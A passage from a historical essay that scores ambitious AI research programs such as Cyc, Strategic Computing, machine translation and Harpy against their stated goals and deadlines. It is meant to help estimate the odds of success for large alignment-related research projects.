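The Pilot's Associate did not achieve its goal on schedule, and its method never achieved it later. It is less clear whether other methods have. Fighter aircraft now combine data from many sensors automatically, and experimental AI systems have flown a fighter in mock combat. But an assistant that discusses tactics with the pilot and replans the mission does not appear to be in routine service. Language models make such an assistant look feasible, so that could soon change.

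Naval battle management was an on-time success if the standard is a working system that helped the navy with planning, but only a partial success by the full 1983 description. Speech recognition had the clearest numerical target in the plan and probably met it on time, though it was not an application in its own right.

One of the three applications succeeded on time, but Strategic Computing as a whole did not. Its central promise was to combine advances in several fields into machines that could see, reason and act, and it never did. The program is best scored as a success by other means with substantial by-products. We can judge this because Cooper's applications came with dated promises, which Kahn's version would have lacked.

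## Cyc, from 1984 to the present

Cyc (from "encyclopedia", pronounced "psych") is an attempt to write down common sense in a form that a computer can reason with. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had founded in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1995 the work moved to a new company, Cycorp, which still sells the technology. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023, and his many dated forecasts show how his expectations changed.

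### Lenat's diagnosis

The expert systems of the early 1980s often worked well until a case fell slightly outside their rules. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a review by Cycorp staff, gives two examples. One program approved a car loan for an 18-year-old who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. A skin-disease program diagnosed measles when given a description of a rusty 1969 Chevrolet with reddish-brown spots. The specialists who supplied the rules would not have thought to mention that children don't have careers or that cars don't catch diseases.

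Lenat had met a related problem in his own research. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001), a *Los Angeles Times* article, describes Lenat's Automated Mathematician, which used 243 rules of thumb to look for interesting mathematical concepts. It rediscovered several, then moved on to elementary arithmetic and stopped when none of its remaining tasks scored high enough to pursue. Its successor, Eurisko, won a national war-game tournament two years running by exploiting loopholes in the rules, but it also stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that a program can learn only things close to what it already knows, so one that starts with very little soon gets stuck.

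Lenat thought the same was true of reading. He used Bar-Hillel's example, the box in the pen, but proposed to give a machine the knowledge that Bar-Hillel had thought it hopeless to supply. Books would be little help at first, because they leave out what every reader knows. People would have to enter common sense by hand until the program knew enough to read for itself. Once it had learned what people had already written, it would run experiments to discover more.

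Panton and colleagues describe the original plan for Cyc as three ten-year efforts, in knowledge entry, language understanding and automated discovery, each needing 200 to 1,000 person-years. Lenat called the first stage "priming the pump". If done one after another, the three efforts would have ended around 2014.

### Writing down what everybody knows

In *CYC* (1985), the first published plan for the project, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd started from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. Their first article was about coke, a hard, gray, porous fuel used to extract metals from ores. They recorded the stated facts and moved each one to the most general concept it applied to. Then they added what the writer had taken for granted, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that nobody would make coke from coal unless the result was worth more than the coal. Finally, they tested the program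 with questions a reader of the article should be able to answer, and filled any gaps this exposed.

Understanding a short text could require a surprising amount of background knowledge. A reader infers from "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. For Cyc to infer this too, the team needed rules about how news of famous people reaches their rivals. They then wanted to explain why people pass on news, which led them to draw a chart of human motives.

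Even a simple sentence could be ambiguous. An article on grebes, a family of water birds, mentioned their small wings, and the team found six possible meanings. The wings might be short in absolute terms, for instance, or shorter than those of other water birds. The intended meaning was that they are small in proportion to the body, by the standards of water birds. The team gave each meaning its own notation.

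The plan was affordable only if most of the work was much easier than this. Lenat and colleagues estimated that the encyclopedia had about 400 types of article. After encoding one of each, they could hire less-trained people to copy the nearest existing entry and edit it. Someone adding Britannia metal, an alloy, would copy the entry for pewter and change what differed.

### A fact and an inference

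Cyc's notation, CycL, is a form of logic. In a slightly simplified version, with names chosen for readability, the fact that inanimate objects can't run marathons looks like this:

```
(implies (isa ?X InanimateObject)
         (not (canRun ?X Marathon)))

(isa PlanetEarth InanimateObject)
```

The first assertion is a rule. "?X" can stand for anything, and "isa" means "is an instance of". The second classifies the Earth as an inanimate object. If someone asks whether the Earth can run a marathon, Cyc replaces ?X with PlanetEarth, finds that the rule's condition holds, and derives (not (canRun PlanetEarth Marathon)). Panton and colleagues use this question to show how Cyc can display the steps behind an answer.

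Most common sense has exceptions, which ordinary logic handles badly. For example, people can't see each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore distinguishes assertions that are always true from those that are true by default, and when two lines of reasoning conflict, it prefers the one without exceptions, other things being equal. The team had first given every assertion a numerical certainty. According to Lenat's progress report *CYC* (1995), they stopped because nobody knew the real probabilities, and dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

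Assertions can also contradict each other without either being wrong, such as "Dracula is a vampire" and "vampires don't exist." Cyc stores the first in a context for fiction and the second in a context for the real world, and requires consistency only within each context.

Cyc's flexibility made its reasoning slow. To make it faster, Lenat gave up any guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that followed from its assertions, and his staff wrote more than a thousand specialized programs, each of which reasoned quickly about one kind of problem. In 2010 they switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it.

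### The forecasts and what happened

The 1985 plan was to encode the first 400 articles by 1988 and the remaining 30,000 or so between 1988 and 1993. Most articles were a single paragraph, and Lenat and colleagues assumed that one person could encode one paragraph a day. They estimated the work at about 150 person-years, or 30 people for five years. Products would follow in the mid- to late 1990s if the project succeeded.

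Cyc's developers were unusually clear about what would count as failure. If the first 400 articles were not within reach after a few years, they wrote, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". In the fall of 1985 each article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they expected this to fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. If it didn't, they warned, common sense might be much larger than they had assumed.

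The team seems to have dropped these targets without meeting them. It decided to focus on the unstated knowledge behind texts instead of the texts, and in his 1995 report Lenat counted concepts and assertions without mentioning the 400 articles or the 30,000. The change was sensible, but it removed the milestones outsiders could have used to judge the project.

In their 1990 midterm report, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that Cyc was on schedule and would have enough knowledge by 1995 to begin learning for itself, according to Liu's 2025 history of the project, *Cyc*. Around the same time, they estimated that they had entered about 0.1% of common sense and would need 10% to 50%. Meeting the deadline would therefore have taken at least a hundredfold increase in about five years. A 1991 magazine article put this crossover point at ten million facts, to be reached in 1994 or 1995.

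By November 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written assertions, after a hundred person-years of work. This was no more than the team had claimed around 1990, partly because they had since replaced their original notation and re-entered much of the knowledge. In 1995 Lenat recalled that the plan in the early 1980s had been to write a million assertions by hand and then have Cyc learn by reading from the mid-1990s. The milestones in the 1985 article include no such date, and they mention reading only as a possible way to catch up if work on the encyclopedia fell behind.

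By Lenat's account, the team had written the planned amount of knowledge at about the planned time, but it was not enough. He said Cyc was still moving toward the point where it could learn from text, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

In 2001 Cyc had 1.4 million assertions, and Hiltzik estimated that it had taken 500 person-years and $50 million to build. Lenat planned to give away part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc and let the public add to it. Liu reports that Lenat expected 10 million new assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007, which he thought was roughly what a typical person knows. Lenat also expected that by about 2011 Cyc would have learned everything people had written down or could tell it, and would turn to experiments. Cycorp released OpenCyc, but the public contributed far less than expected. Cyc had about 15 million assertions in 2015, and Cycorp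 stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017.

The last milestone was Lenat's declaration in 2016 that Cyc was essentially done. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, he gave this as one reason for bringing it to market, and said that most of the knowledge still to be added concerned particular fields such as finance or cancer medicine. Cyc still didn't learn by reading. In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people at Cycorp checked every new assertion by hand.

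Liu puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The labor is thirteen times the 1985 estimate for encoding the encyclopedia. It falls within the 600 to 3,000 person-years that all three stages described by Panton and colleagues would have taken, but even Cycorp claimed to have completed only the first.

### Customers and outside tests

Cycorp survived for decades, unlike most AI companies of the 1980s. In its first ten years, about half of its revenue came from government agencies, many of them military or intelligence, and the rest from companies. Lenat said Cycorp was profitable and had no debt.

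The best-documented commercial use is at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a type of heart operation. Cyc turned the request into a formal query, searched the patient records and explained why each patient matched. Lenat said in 2019 that this had required about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer requests were already in its knowledge base. If so, the general knowledge saved work, but the figure is Cycorp's own, and much of the reused knowledge could have been ordinary facts about dates, people and medicine that any large database project would need.

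Liu reviewed Cyc's known commercial uses and concluded that all of them relied on standard methods for building expert systems, combining databases and finding information. Some former employees have written anonymously that much of the apparent reasoning came from rules or algorithms programmers had written for each customer's problem. These accounts are hard to check, but they fit the kind of work Cycorp sold.

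Outsiders rarely got to test Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, spent two and a half hours with it in 1994 (Hiltzik gives the year as 1984, when there was hardly anything to test). Pratt was impressed by how it found inconsistencies between databases, but it got stuck on questions such as "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?" Cyc couldn't find the relevant facts among all the others, a problem Cycorp's programmers later told him they had fixed.

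Cyc did better in a Pentagon exercise in July 1998. Each team received 300 pages of material to put into its system, and then complicated questions about strategy. Cyc scored higher than the dozen or so other systems combined, but Hiltzik's source for this is Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc.

### Did Cyc fail?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. It never became the self-teaching system that Lenat had promised, and Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher who sees little value in hand-written knowledge, has called it the most notorious failure in the history of AI. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who studies common-sense reasoning and is more sympathetic to symbolic methods, wrote in 2016 that most of the field shared this view in milder form.

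Part of the defense of Cyc is that critics can't know what it achieved. Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that an outsider could hardly determine this, because Cycorp had published so little and no systematic evaluation was public. That is a fair reason not to judge the quality of the knowledge base with confidence. It is a weaker defense of the program as a whole, because a company with a system that taught itself by reading would have had strong reason to demonstrate it.

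Others defend the attempt. Benjamin Kuipers, a former adviser to the project who disagreed with parts of its method, told Hiltzik that a knowledge base covering all of common sense was "an absolutely critical goal in AI" and that Lenat deserved credit for the courage to try. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. He thought the open question was how to encode and use that knowledge, and he places Lenat's answer in a tradition of formal logic that goes back to Aristotle.

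Marcus went further in 2023, when he and Lenat argued that AI still needs something like Cyc. Language models produce plausible text that may be false, whereas Cyc can show the steps behind its conclusions. Marcus and Lenat therefore suggested combining them, with language models translating English into CycL and Cyc doing the reasoning.

Liu points out that this proposal undermines the original argument for Cyc. Lenat had maintained for decades that a program couldn't understand language without a large stock of common sense, which people would have to supply by hand. By 2023 Cyc had the hand-written knowledge but still read poorly, and Lenat wanted to use systems without such knowledge to do the reading. A combined system might still be worth building, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences, but it would need a different justification.

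### A goal with long odds

Lenat may never have expected to succeed. In his 1995 report, he wrote that he and Mary Shepherd began the work "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try." A 2001 magazine profile by Clive Thompson, excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, reports that Lenat estimated a 10% to 20% chance of success, after twenty years and tens of millions of dollars. In another profile, *DOUG LENAT*, he talks about a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works. These estimates are close to the 10% that Christiano gives ARC.

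If Lenat held these views in 1984, it would be wrong to treat the original goal as a forecast that turned out false. Someone who gives a project a 15% chance should expect it to fail, and one failure is very weak evidence that the estimate was too high. Suppose a funder thinks projects of this kind are equally likely to have a success rate of 15% or 2%. Failure has a probability of 0.85 under the first hypothesis and 0.98 under the second. After one failure, the funder should lower the probability of the first hypothesis only from 50% to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.98), or about 46%.

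But the 1995 and 2001 statements are recollections, from a time when Cyc was already behind schedule. The 1985 article does not estimate the chance of success. Lenat and colleagues called their central hypothesis humble and brash, and conceded that they might fail in some ways. They also claimed that AI researchers had known enough for years to build such a system, and that nobody had sat down and done it. A reader would not have guessed that one of them thought the odds were four to one against, or worse. However, Thompson writes that the slim chance was what appealed to Bobby Inman, the head of MCC, which suggests that Lenat had been frank with his funder.

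Lenat's later forecasts are harder to excuse. He had expected to miss his earlier goal, but he expected Cyc to be learning by 1995 and to reach 100 million assertions by 2007. Each forecast put the breakthrough a few years away, although Cyc had not yet shown that it could learn by reading at all.

A founder's candor doesn't affect a success prior, however, because Cyc missed its goal whether or not Lenat expected it to. It does affect how far to discount founders' own estimates. Cyc's beginning, as Lenat remembered it, supports a smaller discount, but the forecasts of 1990 and 2001 support a larger one.

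### How language models acquired common sense

In his 1995 report, Lenat compared two sentences to show why machines needed Cyc. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, but that a program that knew a few things about police and demonstrators could settle them easily.

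Researchers later collected sentences of this type, called Winograd schemas, as a test of common sense. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of a standard set right, and current models solve them easily. Lenat had often cited the test as a measure of real understanding, but Cycorp doesn't appear to have published a score for Cyc.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Suppose the sentence about fearing violence comes from a news story that later quotes an officer explaining the arrests. A model that links "they" to the police will predict the rest of the story slightly better than one that doesn't. Over billions of passages, these small improvements add up to something that works like knowledge of how police and demonstrators behave, although nobody wrote it down as a rule.

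Lenat was right that authors rarely state common sense. One of his examples was that you have to be awake to eat, which no encyclopedia mentions. But authors constantly rely on common sense in what they write. In stories, people wake up before they have breakfast, and a model can learn the pattern from text that never states it.

Lenat's mistake about statistics is understandable, because he was thinking of simple counts. In his example, a typing error has Huck resting his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock". Someone relying on counts of neighboring words would choose "sock", since it often occurs near "toes", while someone using common sense would choose "dock". A modern language model uses the whole sentence, including "wooden", and easily chooses "dock". In 1984 nobody had the computing power or the digital text to train such a model, so Lenat was right, for that decade and the next,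 that machine learning would not soon produce common sense.

Language models also do most of what Lenat hoped Cyc would do for ordinary software. In 1995 he imagined word processors that would expand an outline into full paragraphs or notice that an author had promised to return to a subject and never did, and people now routinely use language models for both.

### Scoring Cyc

Cyc did not start learning from text by 1995 or by any of the later target dates, so it was not an on-time success. A lenient scorer could give it credit for the million assertions it had by then, but these were only a means to the goal.

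Cyc is not a late success either. It could still become one, since Cycorp still exists, but after forty years Cyc shows no sign of learning by itself. The most promising route Lenat saw at the end of his life relied on language models for the step that had always held Cyc back.

The program is best scored as a success by other means, because neural networks trained on text acquired broad common sense about twenty-five years after the 1995 deadline. These networks can answer questions about what they read. They have also begun to produce new mathematics, which Lenat built the Automated Mathematician to do and which was part of what he wanted from Cyc's final stage. They still make mistakes that a person wouldn't, as Cyc did.

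Cyc's by-products are modest for a project that cost $200 million. They include the knowledge base, useful work on representing contexts and exceptions in logic, and a company that supported itself by selling expert systems long after most of its competitors were gone. Few researchers outside Cycorp built on any of it, partly because the company kept its best work private.

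## What the five programs have in common and where they differ

Dartmouth and the Fifth Generation each have two rows in the table below because each had a modest aim and a much more ambitious one.

| Program | Stated goal | Stated date | On time? | Late, by its own method? | By other means? | By-products | Years from stated date to success by other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, literal aim | A significant advance on one of four problems | Summer 1956 | Narrowly yes | – | – | Lisp, a theory of prediction, the field's name | – |
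| Dartmouth, ambitious aim | Machines that use language, form concepts, solve human problems and improve themselves | None | No date to meet | No | Largely | As above | About 70, counted from 1956 |
| Machine translation | Useful automatic translation in important fields | 1959 at the latest | No | No | Yes | Systran, Meteo, computational linguistics | 57 to 65 |
| Fifth Generation, official target | A parallel machine making 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second | 1992 | Roughly yes | – | – | Trained researchers, Guarded Horn Clauses | – |
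| Fifth Generation, public vision | Computers that converse, translate and give expert advice | 1990s | No | No | Mostly | As above | 20 or more |
| Strategic Computing | Machines that see, reason and act, in three military applications | 1992 | No, though one application succeeded | No | Mostly; the pilot's assistant is doubtful | Navlab, DART | 28, for driverless vehicles |
| Cyc | Enough common sense to learn by reading | 1995 | No | No | Yes | A knowledge base, methods for handling contexts, a company | About 25 |

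None of the five programs reached its ambitious goal on time, and none reached it later by its own method. But other people have since achieved most of what all five were meant to achieve.

The delays in the last column vary widely, mainly because the programs started at different times. The deadlines they missed ranged from the 1950s to the 1990s, but nearly all the goals became achievable between 2016 and the mid-2020s. Lenat missed by fewer years than Dostert, the Georgetown linguist, because he started thirty years later, not because he was a better forecaster. The average delay is therefore a poor guide to how late a new program would be.

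### What the planners thought was missing

The planners generally blamed slow progress on the lack of something they could supply themselves: better programs at Dartmouth, dictionaries and rules at Georgetown, fast inference at ICOT, faster computers and larger expert systems at DARPA, and hand-written common sense at Cyc. The eventual progress came mostly from developments outside these programs, namely cheap processors developed for computer games, text that people had put online for other reasons, and algorithms that could learn from it.

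Translation is the best-documented case. Hutchins (2014) writes that researchers became disillusioned when they ran into "semantic barriers", problems of meaning that they saw no straightforward way to solve. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. They also blamed these for the failure of Warren Weaver's 1949 statistical proposal, although researchers had given theoretical reasons for dropping it. One magazine had noticed the shortage of text as early as 1954, writing that computer translation would have no practical value until machines could read a printed page (quoted in Hutchins, 2014). Dostert assumed that such machines would arrive very soon.

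By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and the Canadian parliament had published its debates in English and French in computer-readable form. Brown and colleagues at IBM extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences from the debates. In one experiment they used the 9,000 most common words of each language and first assumed that every French word was an equally likely translation of every English one. The program used these probabilities to estimate which words matched in 40,000 sentence pairs, used the matches to improve the probabilities, and repeated both steps.

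The model learned that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*, a translation found in any dictionary. It also learned that the most likely translation of "hear" is *bravo*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

Lenat came closer than most to identifying what was missing, since Cyc's machines did lack common sense. But Lenat (1995) thought a program needed knowledge before it could understand language or learn, and needed both abilities to acquire knowledge. Language models avoid this circular dependency by acquiring language and knowledge together, from the same text.

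### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) offers one explanation for the pattern. Sutton argues that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount they have were fixed. They then have few ways to improve a program other than building in what people know about the task. This always helps at first, but progress later levels off, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to take advantage of faster machines. Somebody else then overtakes the program with search, which tries out many possibilities, or with learning from data or experience.

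Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Early vision researchers programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes, whereas modern neural networks have very little of this built in and perform much better.

The speeds given by Brown and colleagues imply that computers became about 18 times faster per decade, so researchers starting a ten-year program could expect much better machines by its end. But DARPA's planners had estimated that the land vehicle needed computers 250 to 3,000 times faster than those of 1983. At that rate, reaching those speeds would take roughly 19 to 28 years, until sometime between 2002 and 2011. The calculation is crude, and DARPA was counting on parallel computers to shorten the wait.

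Machine translation and Cyc fit Sutton's account well, since in both cases systems that learned from text overtook rules that people had written. Two parts of Strategic Computing, its statistical speech recognition and Navlab's neural network, also fit it well.

The results of ICOT and DARPA, the two programs that invested most in fast computers, are harder to explain. Both expected much more computation and paid for machines to provide it, but ICOT never achieved natural conversation, and DARPA failed to achieve two of its three applications. Roland and Shiman call software the weak link in Strategic Computing because it improved far more slowly than the hardware. Most problems in symbolic AI had to be solved one step at a time, so they were hard to divide among many processors.

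Sutton's defenders could reply that the lesson applies only to methods that can use the extra computation, and that hand-written rules can't. That is reasonable, but it makes the lesson less useful for choosing a method in advance. Logical inference is a form of search, which Sutton lists as one of the two methods that scale. Several of ICOT's programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, but they didn't have enough knowledge to search through.

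Chess doesn't have this problem, because its rules are complete and the result of a game is never in doubt. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. Sutton treats this as a defeat for researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess, while *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) calls it a landmark success for symbolic AI. The two descriptions are compatible, since Deep Blue manipulated explicit symbols and also needed a lot of computation.

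Another objection is that the programs lacked data as well as computation. Sutton mentions huge training sets only in passing, but a modern computer at Georgetown in 1954 would have had almost no Russian text to learn from.

Better algorithms mattered too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60% using algorithms developed since then. The paper also cites an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that algorithmic progress has had the same effect as doubling the available computation about every nine months.

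Algorithms and computation are hard to separate, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time, to transformers, which can process a whole passage at once. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The benefit of each change depends on the amount of computation, so a researcher with a small computer could easily have underestimated it. The finding relies on extrapolation and is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have performed at larger scales.

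Sutton's account is therefore a better explanation of why hand-written knowledge lost than of when the goals became achievable. The early programs would have failed even with the right method, because in the 1950s neither statistics nor neural networks had the data or computing power to succeed.

### Scale, targets and management

The five programs had little in common as organizations. DARPA spent more than 130,000 times as much on Strategic Computing over a decade as the Rockefeller Foundation gave Dartmouth for one summer, before adjusting for inflation. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long. Cyc, by contrast, had the same leader and the same basic plan for almost forty years.

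ICOT had a fixed term of ten years and borrowed most of its staff from companies. Haridi and Sundström's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* argues that this forced a compromise between ICOT's scientific and industrial work, because it could not get the most out of both. Bad management probably did some damage, particularly at DARPA, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures, because programs run in such different ways all fell short.

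Numerical targets were easier to meet than open-ended ones, partly because planners could choose numbers they had some idea how to reach. ICOT roughly met its speed target, Lenat's staff wrote their million assertions, and the land vehicle passed its demonstrations. But the machines still couldn't converse, learn by reading or scout across open country, the abilities these milestones were supposed to lead to.

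People also tended to shift their attention toward what they knew how to improve. By 1989, specialists quoted by the Los Angeles Times thought the Fifth Generation had turned from artificial intelligence to parallel processing and logic programming. Roland and Shiman write that by 1991 the DARPA manager responsible for new computer designs had come to treat speed as an end in itself, with a goal of a trillion operations per second.

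All five programs had by-products, but this is the least reliable column of the table because much of the evidence comes from participants. Tick (1992), who had worked at ICOT, considered the training of a generation of computer scientists one of ICOT's main successes, but admitted in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that his opinions were unsubstantiated. He recommended a permanent institute that would train researchers in the same way without having to produce advanced technology by a deadline. R. V. Guha, who helped build Cyc, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in it have touched most people's lives. These include ways to represent context and to organize concepts into hierarchies. Others worked on the same problems, so it is hard to tell how much credit Cyc deserves.

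### Stopping a field too early

The programs also ended differently. Sponsors withdrew from machine translation, DARPA canceled the land vehicle, and ICOT closed when its funding ran out. Only Cyc kept going, so its history helps test what supporters can say of any canceled program, that it needed more time. That history suggests that more years would not have made hand-written knowledge a route to broad abilities, though one case can't settle the question.

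Ending a program can still harm the field around it. The ALPAC committee wanted basic research on language to continue, but Hutchins recalls that other scientists and the public took its report to mean that machine translation was hopeless. For years, it was almost shameful to be interested in the subject. Neural network research also suffered after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical analysis of simple networks in 1969. *AI Generations* (2025) says that their critique contributed to a pause in the research and pushed many people toward expert systems. Both fields later produced methods that achieved the goals of the five programs.

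It is less clear how much the stoppages delayed progress. If Brown and colleagues were right about the obstacles, more money in 1966 would not have produced good statistical translation, because the computers and text it required did not exist yet. Research that continued in Europe and Japan did not produce it sooner either.

The greater danger is that nobody will be ready when conditions change. The IBM group could return to Weaver's idea partly because speech researchers had kept using statistical methods. The group adapted their search procedure and, in one test, used a language model built for speech recognition. A funder can reasonably stop paying for a method that isn't working, but should keep a few people working on the alternatives. Ideas that failed because they lacked some resource are also worth trying again once that resource becomes cheap.

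### Why the five cases are not independent

All five programs relied mainly on symbolic AI, so their failures are weaker evidence about ambitious AI programs than five failures with unrelated causes would be. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* describes symbols and rules as the dominant way of understanding thought in the second half of the twentieth century, in linguistics and cognitive science as well as in AI. Experts in neighboring fields therefore probably shared the assumption that turned out to be wrong.

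The early programs also shared people and funders. Hutchins (1997) dates the beginning of machine translation to a letter that Weaver wrote in March 1947, when he directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation later paid for Dartmouth through Robert Morison, who worked in its biological and medical research division, according to *Dartmouth workshop*. Nathaniel Rochester, who helped propose the Dartmouth workshop, had helped design the IBM 701, the computer used in the Georgetown demonstration. Jerome Wiesner directed the MIT laboratory that hired Bar-Hillel to study translation, and in 1958 he welcomed McCarthy and Minsky's plan for an AI laboratory.

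The three later programs are linked more directly, because Strategic Computing and MCC, the consortium where Cyc began, were both partly responses to the Fifth Generation. Roland and Shiman also credit the Reagan administration's military spending, the technical ambitions of DARPA's computer researchers, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. Fear of Japan helped both American programs raise money at a time when expert systems were the most promising technology available. Strategic Computing and MCC later shared a leader, Craig Fields, who lost his post as director of DARPA in April 1990 and became president of MCC within months, while Cyc was still there.

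Nearly all the successes by other means depended on neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so they are connected too. The five programs therefore count as fewer than five independent observations when estimating a prior for success. DARPA's speech recognition work is a partial exception, since it used statistical methods and probably met its target.

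## AI programs that met their goals and are missing from the list

A list of AI programs known for overpromising leaves out the ones that met their goals. The more closely those goals resemble an alignment moonshot's, the more these programs should raise a funder's estimate of the moonshot's odds.

### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–1976

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, had also chaired ALPAC. According to Roberts, Pierce said nobody could make a computer understand human speech. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* recounts that his own advisers, among them Allen Newell, recommended a much easier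 goal. Roberts accepted it and committed $3 million a year for five years.

The advisers specified a system that, by 1976, could understand connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but could use an artificial grammar and handle only one narrow task. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

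Harpy, a speech-understanding system built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the specification in September 1976. Its task was to retrieve documents on request. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that it had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, misunderstood 5% of sentences and needed only about a tenth of the computing allowed.

Harpy's designers compiled every sentence the grammar permitted, with its pronunciations, into one large network before anyone spoke. Each path through the network was a possible sentence. As the sounds came in, Harpy compared them with the paths and kept only the best match and those close behind it. This technique, now called beam search, saved a great deal of computing. Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, followed every path to the end and was much slower.

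The artificial grammar made the task easier than the 1,011-word vocabulary suggests. On average, only about 33 words could come next at any point in a sentence, so a five-word sentence had roughly 33⁵, or 39 million, possible forms, compared with about 10¹⁵ if any word could follow any other. Carnegie Mellon's other main system, Hearsay-II, misunderstood about 16% of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one.

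People disagreed about whether the program had succeeded. DARPA and the researchers hadn't settled the details of the tests in advance, and some DARPA managers concluded that the program had missed its objectives. DARPA dropped the five-year follow-on that Roberts had planned. J. C. R. Licklider, an earlier head of the computing office, thought the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had no impressive device to show (quoted by the National Academies). The decision to drop the follow-on may have had little to do with the results. Norberg's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) covers attempts by George Heilmeier, then DARPA's director, to cut AI research, and speech recognition in particular.

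The objection that the target was too easy predates Harpy. A note preserved in the Stanford AI laboratory's archive, SAILDART (1973), argued that the project had already shown what was possible for a few speakers and a very limited range of subjects.

Speech Understanding Research met its written specification on time. It did not meet Roberts's original goal, since systems that could handle 10,000 words and unfamiliar speakers arrived only in the 1990s. If his advisers hadn't talked him out of that goal, the program might now be a sixth famous disappointment. Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon, called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI that had come true on time and within budget. He had an interest in saying so, but he was also conceding that such successes were rare.

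### Deep Blue

Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Deep Blue grew out of a student project that began at Carnegie Mellon in 1985, and IBM hired its main designers in 1989 to build a machine that could beat the champion. Garry Kasparov, the champion, beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. IBM improved the machine, and it won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

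Deep Blue's special-purpose chips examined about 200 million positions per second and scored each one with a formula that combined thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. Engineers had chosen and tuned these features with help from grandmasters. Deep Blue reached its goal, but IBM doesn't seem to have set a public deadline, so it can't count as on time. It came thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

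Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world, but its success also meant less than early AI researchers would have expected, because it could do nothing else. They had believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", according to a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes.

### The driving contests

In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without a crew by 2015. To speed up the research, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose autonomous vehicle completed a 142-mile desert course fastest, within a ten-hour limit. Fifteen vehicles started on 13 March 2004, and the best covered a little over seven miles.

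DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005, on a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Its lasers identified drivable ground close to the car, and its software learned how that ground looked in camera images. The software then searched the images for similar ground beyond the lasers' range, which let Stanley drive faster.

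In DARPA's Urban Challenge in November 2007, driverless vehicles had to travel 60 miles through mock city streets in under six hours, obeying traffic laws and avoiding other cars. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon's vehicle won.

DARPA met its desert goal nineteen months late and its city goal at the first attempt. The army fell far short of the 2015 target. The contests look less encouraging, though, for someone deciding whether to back a particular team. About 195 teams entered in 2005, and only four, or 2%, completed the course in time. Many of the others were amateurs with little money, but the result still shows that the odds of someone reaching a goal can be much higher than the odds for any one team.

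### AlphaFold at the CASP contests

AlphaFold is the best example of an AI program that solved a hard scientific problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had been trying for about fifty years to predict that shape from the order of its amino acids. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has measured their progress every two years by having teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published.

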